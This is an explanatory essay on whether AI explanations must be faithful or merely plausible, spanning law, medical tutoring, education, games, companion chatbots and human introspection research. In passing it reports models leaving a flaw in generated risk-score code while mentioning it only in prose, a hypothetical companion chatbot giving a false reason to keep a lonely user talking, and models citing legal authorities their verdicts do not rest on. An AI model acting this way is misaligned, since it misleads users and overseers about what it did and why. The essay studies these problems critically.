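The European Union bans some predictions however well they are explained. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. Profiling here means using personal data, such as where someone lives or how much they owe, to evaluate them. An explanation that someone was rated high-risk solely because of their debts and neighbourhood could be faithful, but the prediction would still be illegal.

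The ban doesn't cover AI that helps people assess someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Police systems that predict reoffending from more than profiling are legal but count as high-risk, so they come under the Act's stricter rules and, eventually, its right to an explanation.

Enforcing the word "solely" requires a faithful account of how the tool works. A developer could claim that the tool relies on verified facts when it relies on a profile, and Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment suggests that a well-chosen explanation would persuade many lawyers, so regulators will need to test the tool itself.

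### Language models in legal decisions

A language model has no short formula that a court could publish, so Rudin's remedy isn't available if someone uses one to assess defendants. It doesn't seem to make up for this with better predictions. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave three models descriptions of 1,000 Broward defendants and asked whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The models, which included GPT-4o, were no more accurate than COMPAS or members of the public, and they predicted reoffending too often. Current models might do better.

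Some influences on these predictions would be hard to guess from any explanation. Adding a photograph made the models' predictions more accurate, but the researchers think this happened regardless of what the picture showed. Telling the models to ignore race and avoid illegal discrimination sometimes sharply reduced the number of people they predicted would reoffend. A model asked to justify a prediction would probably cite the defendant's record instead.

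A legal decision can also be explained by the law or precedent it rests on. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested whether models' verdicts depend on the legal authorities they cite. To illustrate the method, the paper describes prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters without consent. The researchers ask a model whether this violates the right to private life, then whether the same facts violate the ban on torture. A model whose verdicts depend on the law should often give a different verdict the second time.

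In one study, researchers told seven open-weight models to name the authority they relied on. The models named the right one in at least two-thirds of their answers, and often in all of them. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, swapping the legal question changed 30% to 77% of verdicts, depending on the model and the question. Some of those changes were noise. For one pair of human-rights questions, the swap changed 31% to 59% of verdicts, but merely rewording the original question changed 14% to 23%.

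A verdict can stay the same even when the explanation is faithful, because the same facts can violate two laws or neither. Sadhu and colleagues accept this, and consider cases where the right answers differ to be the cleaner test. Their lowest figures are the least convincing. When they replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" in a task about US precedents, at most 22% of answers changed. But they left the surrounding text in place, and a good lawyer could often work out the answer from that. Each comparison used only about 30 cases, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a correct citation is weak evidence that the verdict depended on it.

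*Judge AI* is more favourable, describing GPT as a competent but formalistic judge that follows legal rules and disregards non-legal factors. Both findings can be true, because a model may usually reach the verdict the law requires even if its written reasons don't reliably show how it did so.

Language models can also help people build risk scores, and the danger there may be that an explanation reassures readers too much. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that predict, for instance, which children would be in danger if child-protection workers did not step in. The records include children who may look safe only because workers helped them. A program that ignores this can make the same kind of mistake as the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients low-risk.

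Without a hint, the newest models dealt with the problem in only 23% of their child-welfare programs. In 57% of responses, they mentioned it in the accompanying text but left it in the code. Some of those explanations faithfully described the program as predicting outcomes under past practice. They would have warned a careful reader, but someone who assumed that the model had fixed what it mentioned would have used a flawed score. When Zhang and Coston specified what to predict and how, almost every program was right.

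Bail records can mislead a program in the same way. A defendant whom a judge kept in jail could not skip a court date, so a program that learns from everyone's records may rate people like that defendant as safe to release.

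## When is a plausible explanation enough for teaching or storytelling?

A pupil who asks a chatbot why the seasons change wants to learn about the Earth, not how the model computed its answer, whereas a defendant who asks about a risk score wants to know how the system produced it. This difference is the best argument for accepting plausible explanations in teaching, and the 5! example is a simple illustration of it. But pupils have trouble noticing when an explanation is false, so a tutor's explanations have to be correct as well as convincing. Schools also use AI to judge students, and those students have much the same reasons as defendants to want to know the real basis for a decision.

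### Teaching medicine from MYCIN's rules

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford tried to teach with faithful explanations by building a tutoring program, GUIDON, on top of MYCIN, the expert system for infections. MYCIN looked like ideal teaching material because it chose drugs for meningitis about as well as Stanford's specialists and could report every rule it used. *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction for Medical Diagnosis* (Clancey, Shortliffe and Buchanan, 1979) describes how GUIDON kept MYCIN's 450 rules unchanged and added 200 more about how to conduct a lesson. Students discussed a patient's case with GUIDON, which compared their ideas with MYCIN's.

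Clancey's *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (1986) describes an exchange that showed the problem with this plan. A student cited a patient's age, 34, as a reason to suspect that the bacterium Neisseria had caused the patient's meningitis. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for Neisseria. Yet one of MYCIN's rules links Neisseria to patients between 15 and 55. That rule has four other conditions, including that the infection is bacterial, and MYCIN hadn't yet checked them all, so it had drawn no conclusion. GUIDON's reply matched the state of MYCIN's reasoning but was medically false.

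*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) explains why MYCIN's record of its rules taught so little. Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. It tried the rules for each goal in the order in which people had entered them, so in one consultation it asked about brain surgery, then crowded living conditions, then drinking. A student who wanted to know why drinking came last could get a true answer, but it would be about data entry rather than medicine.

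The rules also didn't state the purpose of their conditions. According to one rule, if a patient was over 17 and an alcoholic, a bacterium called Diplococcus might be causing the infection. Only the alcoholism was evidence for Diplococcus. The age condition stopped MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. MYCIN had no record of this difference, so a student who read the rule could easily conclude that being over 17 was a risk factor.

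As with the tetracycline rule, the medical reasons were usually missing too. Clancey realised that doctors who followed such rules often couldn't justify them either, because experts tend to go straight from the signs to a likely diagnosis without thinking through the biology. Students need the biology to remember the rules and understand new ones, so even a perfectly faithful record of an expert doctor's thoughts might teach them poorly. This is a stronger argument than Agarwal and colleagues' point that faithful explanations may be too complex, because simplifying a record can't add knowledge that was never in it.

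Clancey once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he decided a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

A separate program supplied the reasons missing from MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules about bacterial meningitis. It fitted each rule into a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about drinking, it explained that alcoholic patients may breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that their defences are weaker. MYCIN used none of this to reach a diagnosis, so the explanation was unfaithful to how MYCIN worked, but it was much better for teaching.

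Such an explanation has to stop somewhere, since the reasons for the tetracycline rule alone go all the way down to chemical bonds. Clancey thought an explanation satisfies people when it reaches ideas they already have. The right stopping point therefore depends on the student and can't be found in a record of the program's reasoning.

Students also need to learn a method of diagnosis, and MYCIN's exhaustive search was a poor one to copy. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger (1981) rebuilt the system to reason more like a doctor. For example, when a patient had a stiff neck and a headache, the program raised meningitis as a possibility straight away, then searched for questions that would distinguish between the leading diagnoses. It also kept its general strategy separate from the medical facts, so that a tutor could state the strategy to a student.

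Clancey and Letsinger changed MYCIN until a faithful account of its strategy was worth teaching, though they could have written a more plausible account of its search instead. Despite GUIDON's failure, then, faithful explanations can teach well when the lesson is how to solve a problem and the system solves it in a way students should imitate. Clancey's argument rests mainly on sample dialogues and a close study of the rules, rather than students' exam results.

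### How far can a tutor simplify?

Clancey describes an explanation that was useful even though it was false. Low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine suggests that meningitis is bacterial rather than viral or fungal. Medical students remembered this by picturing the bacteria eating the glucose. Biological research had discredited that story by 1983, but it still helped students remember what the test result meant.

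This is the hardest case for anyone who wants explanations to be correct. The story is harmless as a memory aid, but a student who mistook it for real biology might use it to draw a wrong conclusion about another disease. A teacher can largely prevent this by telling students that the story is only a memory aid.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general rule. It separates explanations that help developers check a model from explanations that help people understand a recommendation or a subject. The second kind should use plain language and less detail, and how much they can simplify depends on the stakes. In teaching or other low-stakes uses, a coarse explanation and a proportionate check are enough. As the stakes rise, the explanation should leave out less and the checks should become stricter. If a system can't verify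 a high-stakes explanation, it should normally withhold it or ask a person to confirm it. Whatever the stakes, an explanation must not give a reason that its evidence doesn't support.

Meske and colleagues list five qualities that an explanation may need. The story about glucose has only some of them.

| Quality | What it means | Does "the bacteria eat the glucose" have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | It makes sense to the reader | Yes |
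| Fidelity | It matches the decision or evidence that it claims to represent | No, if the tutor's sources are up to date |
| Truthfulness | It is factually correct | No |
| Domain validity | It agrees with accepted professional knowledge | The test result does, but the reason doesn't |
| Actionability | It helps someone make a responsible decision | Partly, since it helps students recall the test result |

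The meaning of "fidelity" depends on what an AI system is explaining. When the system explains another model's decision, the explanation has to match that model's decision logic, so fidelity means nearly the same thing as faithfulness. An explanation that teaches a subject only has to match its sources. A tutor's account of photosynthesis can agree with a good textbook regardless of how the language model composed it, and that agreement seems the right standard for a lesson.

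This is a better guide than Agarwal and colleagues' chart because it lets a tutor leave things out but not make things up. But omissions can mislead too. The lender's notice that left out high utilisation gave only true reasons, yet it could still have kept the applicant from getting a loan. Meske and colleagues want experts in the field and the organisation using the system to decide which factors an explanation must always include. But a lender or a school may prefer to omit the factors that would cause it trouble.

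The proposal draws on theory and on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. The researchers also drew sample screens but did not test them on users. They noted during their visits to the nursing staff that some felt more confident after a short, confident explanation, even when they didn't fully understand the system's logic. This might equally reflect good teaching or over-reliance, and only a test of what people learned could distinguish the two.

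### What learners gain from AI explanations

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, ran such a test with 400 American adults who had failed a question about fencing a field. The participants practised turning similar problems into equations. In one, a dog daycare uses 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard and leaves a 10-foot gap for a gate, so the answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. After each of three problems, participants received one of four kinds of feedback:

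- the correct equation alone
- the correct equation with a ready-made explanation and a diagram
- all of that and, after a wrong answer, a few sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash about the participant's own mistake
- a conversation in which Gemini asked questions to guide them to the answer

Explanations of people's own mistakes had no detectable advantage over ready-made ones, and neither kind was reliably better than the correct equation alone. People who had conversations corrected 64% of their mistakes during them. On later test questions like the ones they had practised, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read explanations, enough to put an average student ahead of about 59% of the explanation readers.

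The conversations nearly doubled the length of the session, so part of the gain may come from extra practice time. Still, Asher and colleagues had predicted that the conversations wouldn't help, so wishful thinking is less likely to explain the result. The experiment covered one narrow skill in a single session, but it suggests that even a clear explanation of the right answer may teach people little unless they have to do some of the work themselves.

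Earlier trials had similar results. Asher and colleagues describe an experiment in which high school students who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot learned less. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers avoided this harm, but they learned no more than students with a textbook and notes.

These studies were mainly about how to teach, but learners also have to cope with tutors that make mistakes. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave 318 university students a short course in either game theory or Python programming. Two-thirds could use GPT-4o while studying and doing an assignment, but nobody could use it in the exam. The researchers read the chats and sorted the students who had access by how they had mainly used the AI. The table covers the 158 who studied game theory with it.

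| Main way of using the AI | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not use it for the assignment | 33 |
| Copied its answers | 47 |
| Tried problems before asking | 47 |
| Questioned or checked its answers | 7 |
| Found and corrected its mistakes | 24 |

Students who copied answers did little better in the exam than students who had no AI. Those who tried problems first, checked answers or corrected mistakes tended to score higher. Only 24 of the 158 students mainly corrected mistakes, though some of the others may have caught a few. No one did so in Python, because GPT-4o got almost everything right.

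These are correlations, and students who question an AI might have done well without it. In both courses, students who knew more beforehand were more likely to work in one of these active ways. Learners may therefore not catch a tutor's mistakes, because the students who most need a tutor seem the least likely to challenge it. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who had finished high school accepted more than half of the AI's wrong answers to exam problems after reading its full reasoning. Developers and teachers therefore have to make sure that a tutor's explanations are correct before students see them.

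### When AI judges the student

The EU's AI Act lists admissions and marking as high-risk uses of AI, and a student affected by such a decision needs a faithful explanation of it, not just an instructive one.

Suppose marking software gives an essay a C and comments that the second paragraph lacks evidence. This comment only has to be correct to be useful as advice, because the student can then improve the paragraph, whatever led to the C. To explain the mark, though, it has to be faithful. If the software marked the essay down for being short, the student might replace a weak sentence with good evidence, keep the essay at the same length and get another C.

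A school could check whether comments match marks by adapting the tests that researchers use on language models:

1. Mark the same essay several times, to see how much the mark varies by chance.
2. Correct only the fault that the comment names, and mark the essay again.
3. Restore the original, change something that should make no difference, such as the student's name, and mark it once more.

If the mark rises in step 2 and stays the same in step 3, the comment is probably a fair account of the decision. The result is harder to interpret if the mark doesn't rise in step 2, because the comment may be unfaithful or the essay may have another fault that keeps the mark down by itself.

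Marking software might also give too much credit for a convincing argument. Cai and colleagues found that AI judges, on average, rejected fewer wrong answers when each came with a plausible explanation. A student who argues fluently for a wrong answer might benefit in the same way, and the teacher could not tell from the comment "clear reasoning" that the answer was wrong.

If a university's AI system ranks applicants too low for an interview, they may want to correct a mistake or apply again, just as refused borrowers may. A polite paragraph about the strength of the competition would be plausible, and probably true, but it wouldn't help them do either.

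Some colleges and online courses also use AI to predict which students will fail or drop out. In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Radmehr and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict success in five large online courses, then applied five explanation methods to the same models and students. LIME and two versions of SHAP estimate how much each fact about a student contributed to the prediction. DiCE searches for changes to those facts that would alter the prediction, and CEM searches for facts whose presence or absence determines it. The different families of methods identified different facts as important.

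*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, explains that the researchers converted each method's results into scores between 0 and 1 to compare them. A counterfactual doesn't come with such a score, so some of the disagreement may come from the conversion. Some is probably because the methods answer different questions, as did the two ways of choosing a lender's reasons. Swamy and colleagues' result therefore doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong.

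The difference between explanations matters to a teacher who sees only one of them. Suppose one method attributes a student's low score to missed quizzes and another attributes it to rarely watching the lectures. The teacher will probably send a reminder about whichever appears on the screen. Even a faithful explanation wouldn't settle what to do, because the model may be relying on a symptom rather than a cause. A student who rarely watches lectures may have a job with long hours. But with a faithful explanation, the teacher would at least know what to ask about.

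### Human reasons for a computer's moves

Faithfulness seems to matter least in storytelling. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) deliberately gave up faithfulness in a related setting, the computer game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river full of floating logs. A program can learn to play by trial and error, estimating how good each possible move is, but those estimates mean little to most people. The Georgia Tech researchers therefore generated the reasons a human player might give for the same moves, and stated that these need not reflect how the program decides.

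Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, developed the method further:

1. Sixty people played the game, which paused after each move while they said aloud why they had made it.
2. Software turned their speech into text, and the players corrected it. This produced over 2,000 moves with reasons attached.
3. The researchers trained a neural network to turn a description of the board and the move into a reason, much as translation software turns one language into another.
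4. For a new move, the network then wrote its own reason, such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

In the 2017 study, 53 people watched three robots perform the same task in the same way. One gave human-style reasons, one only announced its moves, and one displayed its numerical estimates. For satisfaction, participants most often ranked the robot that gave reasons first and the one that displayed numbers last. One participant said that the robot that gave reasons "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

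In the 2019 study, 128 people rated reasons for five moves. They preferred the network's reasons to ones picked at random from the human players' remarks, but they liked the best human reasons most. The researchers acknowledge that random reasons are a weak comparison, because many have nothing to do with the move.

Participants rated, among other things, whether the reason helped them understand why the agent had behaved as it did. But human players had made the five moves, and the network generated its reasons afterwards. High ratings therefore couldn't mean that participants had understood a program's decision, because no program had made one. The researchers set out to measure plausibility, so this isn't a flaw in their study, but it does show how little we can learn about faithfulness from such ratings.

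Another 65 people compared two versions of the network. One received only the seven-by-seven square of cells around the frog, while the other received the whole board and tended to give longer, more forward-looking reasons.

| Question | Preferred reasons based on the small area | Preferred reasons based on the whole board |
|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
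| Which would you want after a companion robot's mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after it did something unexpected? | 18 | 45 |

Many participants preferred the longer reasons because they seemed to reveal a plan. One said that knowing the plan in advance would let people catch mistakes before the agent made them. But Ehsan and colleagues had found that a game-playing program learned well when it saw only a limited area, and they gave the first network the same view. The reasons people preferred could therefore mention cars and logs that such a program had never seen. If a robot's explanations had the same flaw, someone trying to repair it after an accident would look for the fault in a plan the robot never had.

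The researchers never claimed otherwise, and they say that people who need deeper or more technical explanations may also need other tools. But their participants chose the more plausible explanation for diagnosing mistakes, a task that calls for faithfulness.

Two of the same researchers, Ehsan and Riedl (2021), warn in *Explainability Pitfalls* that explanations can mislead people into misplaced trust even when nobody intends it. Their evidence comes from an experiment with three similar robots, one of which displayed numbers. These were the program's real estimates of how good its moves were, but participants didn't know what the numbers meant or which moves they belonged to. People with a background in AI thought the numbers made the robot seem smarter, and some expected to be able to use them later. People without that background took their own inability to understand the numbers as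 a sign of the robot's intelligence.

The misplaced trust in this case came from real numbers, so faithful information can inspire too much confidence, just as invented reasons can. Ehsan and Riedl recommend explanations that make people stop and think, for instance by asking what the robot would do if the situation were slightly different. Trying to answer can also show people that they can't predict the robot.

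### Fictional characters and companion chatbots

An explanation of a story character's actions usually only has to fit the story, whereas a game character's reasons can mislead someone who wants to repair the program behind it. Suppose a language model writes a story in which a captain burns her own ship. When a reader asks why, the model replies that she wanted to stop her crew from turning back. The captain doesn't exist, so the reply can't misdescribe her thoughts, and it isn't a claim about the model's computation. For questions like this, Agarwal and colleagues are right to put storytelling on the plausible side of their chart.

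A reader who asks why the model chose to have a ship burned is asking about the model, not the story. The model might answer "I wanted a symbol of no return," which sounds like something a novelist would say, but the scene may closely follow one in its training data. A writer who plans to publish the story has a practical reason to check, and can learn more by searching for similar passages than by asking the model again.

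With companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend or partner, it is hard to separate questions asked within a story from questions about the chatbot's real reasons. Suppose a chatbot asks a lonely user to stay longer because it would miss them. The line would be harmless in a play they were writing together. But if the user asked for the real reason, and the company has instructed the chatbot to prolong conversations, the explanation is unfaithful, and the user might cancel an evening with friends because of it.

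The qualities that make a companion appealing also make such an explanation easy to believe. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that people need to be able to relate to a companion's explanations. The participant who thought of the robot as a friend had watched it only in a few short videos. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every night will probably find its explanations even more convincing.

A developer can keep a chatbot's character and still answer questions about the service truthfully. The chatbot can invent a childhood or a favourite film, as long as the user knows it is fiction. When the user sincerely asks why it sent a message, what it has stored about them or whether the company told it to recommend a product, the answer should describe the actual system. Some of these answers don't need to come from the language model. If the app messages everyone who hasn't logged in for two days,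 the developer can write that explanation once and show it to any user who asks.

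## Is it fair to ask machines for faithfulness that people lack?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people often give sincere and sensible but wrong accounts of why they acted. Patients still accept a doctor's reasons for a diagnosis, and the public accepts a judge's reasons for a sentence, though nobody can check whether those reasons actually produced the decision. Some philosophers therefore object that asking AI for more faithful explanations is a double standard.

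The objection works against demands for a complete account of a model's computation. It doesn't justify false explanations, because people can test software in ways they can't test each other and some important uses of an explanation require it to be faithful.

### How well people know their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment disguised as a consumer survey. Passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of the 52 participants mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected the choice, almost everyone said no.

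In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon". This raised the chance that they would later give certain related answers from 10% to 20%. For example, they were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. But they almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

People also blamed things that had made no difference. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched it without the noise.

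Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing the actual causes. People who had only read about an experiment named much the same influences on participants as the participants themselves did. If this theory is right, people's explanations, like Claude's account of carrying the 1, are plausible by default, and they are faithful only when the real cause is obvious.

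The researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection misread the stocking experiment because they expect people to observe the causes of their decision-making rather than the decision-making itself. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs and found the last one softest, without knowing why it seemed softest. This may be a sound defence of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who was refused a loan and wants to know what influenced the lender.

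In later experiments, individuals gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

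Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps straight away, and no more than 26% when the researchers included people who said afterwards that they had noticed. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some participants cited features that only the rejected woman had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn.

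In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) tried a similar trick on 180 shoppers in a Swedish supermarket. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a different jam or tea in each half. Shoppers detected about a third of the swaps, even counting remarks that the second sample was, say, stronger or sweeter. Half the shoppers expected to take home the product they chose. This made no difference to how often they detected jam swaps, but they detected 20% of the tea swaps, compared with 46% for the other shoppers.

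The experiments involved quick choices about unimportant things. A judge who has spent a week on a case may know far more about the reasons for the ruling. But the results still show that a confident, detailed explanation is weak evidence of the real reason, even when the person giving it is sincere.

### The same standard or a stricter one?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that the standard should depend on the stakes, for people and machines alike. They point out that judges who have settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to support it, so their written reasons can hide the real ones. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness is credible. Young (2022) reports research by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about algorithms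 because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Zerilli and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to explain behaviour: by physics, by design, or by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, her friends might say she is saving for a house. They wouldn't describe her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues want AI explanations at a similar level. A car insurer could tell a driver how much age, experience and night driving counted, or say that doing no more than 10% of their driving at night would have earned them the cheapest rate.

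This standard still requires faithfulness. "Mary is saving for a house" leaves out almost everything about her brain, but it is a false explanation if she stayed at home to avoid her former husband. The insurer's statement about night driving can be false in the same way. Zerilli and colleagues have a good argument against demanding every detail, but Jacovi and Goldberg, who want faithful explanations, don't demand every detail either.

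The objection is much weaker as a reason to stop worrying about opaque AI. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out that version in three steps:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent.
3. Therefore, the worry is a mistake.

Hill is right to reject the second step. Both people and machines may be too opaque for some decisions. If judges misreport their reasons, that is an argument for checking them more carefully.

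Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, think machines should sometimes meet a stricter standard. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the plane's stability software, which pushed the nose down. Investigators needed to know that the software's design let one broken sensor cause a disaster. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was pointing too high would not have told them this. Engineers can inspect and change a program much more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold people more responsible for what their programs do.

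They also doubt that every system has reasons anyone could put into words. An image classifier might recognise dogs partly by calculating a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x stands for the colour of one pixel. This doesn't correspond to any ordinary belief about dogs. An explanation in words could only approximate it, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that nobody could verify whether the approximation was faithful. They would explain such systems by their design instead. But an account of the design would do little for someone whom the system had refused a job, so this may be a better argument for keeping such systems away from decisions that people are entitled to understand.

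Software is also easier to test than people, which is another reason to expect more from it. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of people because someone who has already seen a set of stockings can't come to it fresh again. A developer can run one loan application through a model a thousand times, changing a single fact and keeping everything else the same. If a lender can easily check whether its software's stated reason is true, it has little excuse for not checking.

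Zerilli and colleagues accepted that a stricter standard would probably be fair if AI became much more accurate and less biased than people. They saw no similar case for demanding better explanations, because they knew of nobody who thought AI could be more transparent than people. But AI can be more transparent, at least where developers can rerun its decisions.

### Can a good justification replace the real reason?

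Another defence of unfaithful explanations is that people are owed a justification, meaning the facts and rules that make a decision right, regardless of what caused the decision. Unlike London's argument from accuracy in medicine, this view still requires reasons. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about public law, takes a similar approach to government decisions. It proposes keeping the existing standard for human decisions, under which an agency is fully responsible for a decision and must answer questions about it in ordinary language, even if an algorithm helped make it.

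This works well when a rule settles the outcome. Suppose a city gives parking permits only to residents, and its software refuses someone who lives elsewhere. The address justifies the refusal, and the applicant can check it. If the software refused the permit because of the applicant's surname, the city has a serious problem, but this refusal is still correct.

Giving a plausible justification works badly when the decision maker has a choice. Suppose an employer's software rejects Ana for a management job because she has never run a budget, but recommends Ben, who has never run one either. Ana's letter could mention budgets and Ben's could mention his excellent sales record, and each would look reasonable by itself. Ana needs to know why the lack of experience counted against her but not against Ben, and she can't learn that from a justification unless it is also the real reason.

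### What US courts refuse to accept

US law often holds federal agencies to their real reasons for a decision. In SEC v. Chenery (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The Commission said that earlier court decisions required this. The Supreme Court found that they didn't. It refused to uphold the order on other grounds that the Commission argued later, because courts must judge an agency's order by the grounds on which the agency acted.

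The Commission then reconsidered, reached the same result using its own experience of reorganisations, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947. The Court accepted the outcome only after the agency had decided on the new grounds. This requirement ensures that the agency makes the decision Congress gave it, instead of leaving its lawyers to find a reason afterwards. It also means that challengers don't have to argue against a new reason each time they defeat an old one.

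Department of Commerce v. New York (2019) concerned the reason the government gave when it decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the records showed that Ross had been pursuing the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

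The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence could have supported Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the census. It still sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because his stated reason, that the question would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, seemed contrived. Requiring officials to give their real reasons protects the public's ability to argue with the government. Opponents could have proved that the question wouldn't help enforce the Act and still not have changed Ross's mind.

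In other cases, courts don't require the real reason. An appeal court can uphold a correct ruling even if the lower court gave the wrong reason for it, as Chenery acknowledges. Little is lost by ignoring the lower court's reasoning, because the appeal court can answer a question of law for itself. In Whren v. United States (1996), the Supreme Court held that police may stop a driver when they have good grounds to believe the driver broke a traffic law, even if they really want to look for drugs. This rule is more troubling because most drivers break some traffic law sooner or later, so police can nearly always justify a stop, and the justification doesn't reveal whether they chose the driver by race.

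Even when courts insist on the real reason, they don't require officials to disclose everything they were thinking. They rarely question officials about their private thinking, and an agency may have unstated motives alongside a genuine stated one. The law therefore requires roughly as much detail as Zerilli and colleagues recommend, but it also requires the explanation to be honest.

A language model could produce a contrived reason without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a model gives an official a recommendation with a clear paragraph of reasons. If she studies the case, finds the reasons convincing and decides because of them, they are her reasons, however the model reached its recommendation. But if she signs without reading them, nobody has made the decision for those reasons.

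In a US discrimination case, a jury that disbelieves an employer's reason for firing someone may infer that the employer was hiding discrimination. That inference is weaker for a language model, which can misstate its reasons without concealing anything. The experiments with swapped photographs suggest some caution in drawing it about people as well.

### Explanations as arguments

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations that may not be faithful as arguments for people to weigh. They want researchers to look beyond plausibility and faithfulness to *actionability*, or how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. For example, a medical model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

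Yet they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Taken literally, that conflicts with their suggestion. Suppose a model flags a possible blood clot in a breathless patient's lung and cites her swollen calf as a reason. The doctor examines the calf, agrees and orders a scan. This is safe even if the model flagged a clot only because the doctor had already mentioned one. It would be unsafe for the doctor to treat the model's output as independent confirmation and start treatment without the scan.

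The two claims fit together if "acted upon" means relying on the explanation as a report of how the model reached its answer. An argument that the doctor can check doesn't have to be such a report, as long as it is correct and leaves out nothing important. Omissions are the greater danger, because the doctor can examine a swollen calf but may not notice that the model has ignored a symptom. Asking for arguments on both sides may help, though in Si and colleagues' experiment this also made people worse at judging the claims that ChatGPT got right.

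Herrewijnen and colleagues' other proposals are harder to reconcile. They suggest that when a model makes decisions by itself, developers, regulators and the people affected could use its self-explanations to audit, debug and contest those decisions. These uses all treat the explanation as a report of how the model decided. The researchers recognise the danger and call for safeguards, including verification. They also say that self-explanations aren't enough for fully autonomous systems in high-stakes uses. But they argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations, so it isn't clear how anyone would verify them.

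### Producing a reason and explaining a decision

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, proposes a way to decide how much credit an explanation deserves. The paper is about language models that explain people's decisions, such as whether to accept a bet. It separates three achievements:

- predicting what someone will choose
- producing a rationale, meaning a sensible account of why they might have chosen it
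- explaining the decision, which requires evidence that the account matches what actually produced or shaped it

A model might correctly predict that someone will refuse a bet and add a fluent paragraph about how much people hate losing money. The model deserves credit for the prediction and the rationale, but showing that it has explained the decision takes more evidence. Researchers would have to specify the cause they mean and rule out the possibility that the model merely wrote a reason to fit the choice. For instance, they could describe the same bet in terms of gains instead of losses and check whether people's choices change as the explanation implies.

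Wang's distinction applies when people ask a model to explain decisions they made themselves. If a manager rejects Ana on instinct and asks a chatbot for a professional explanation, the chatbot will provide a rationale, but even a complete record of its computation wouldn't show why the manager rejected her.

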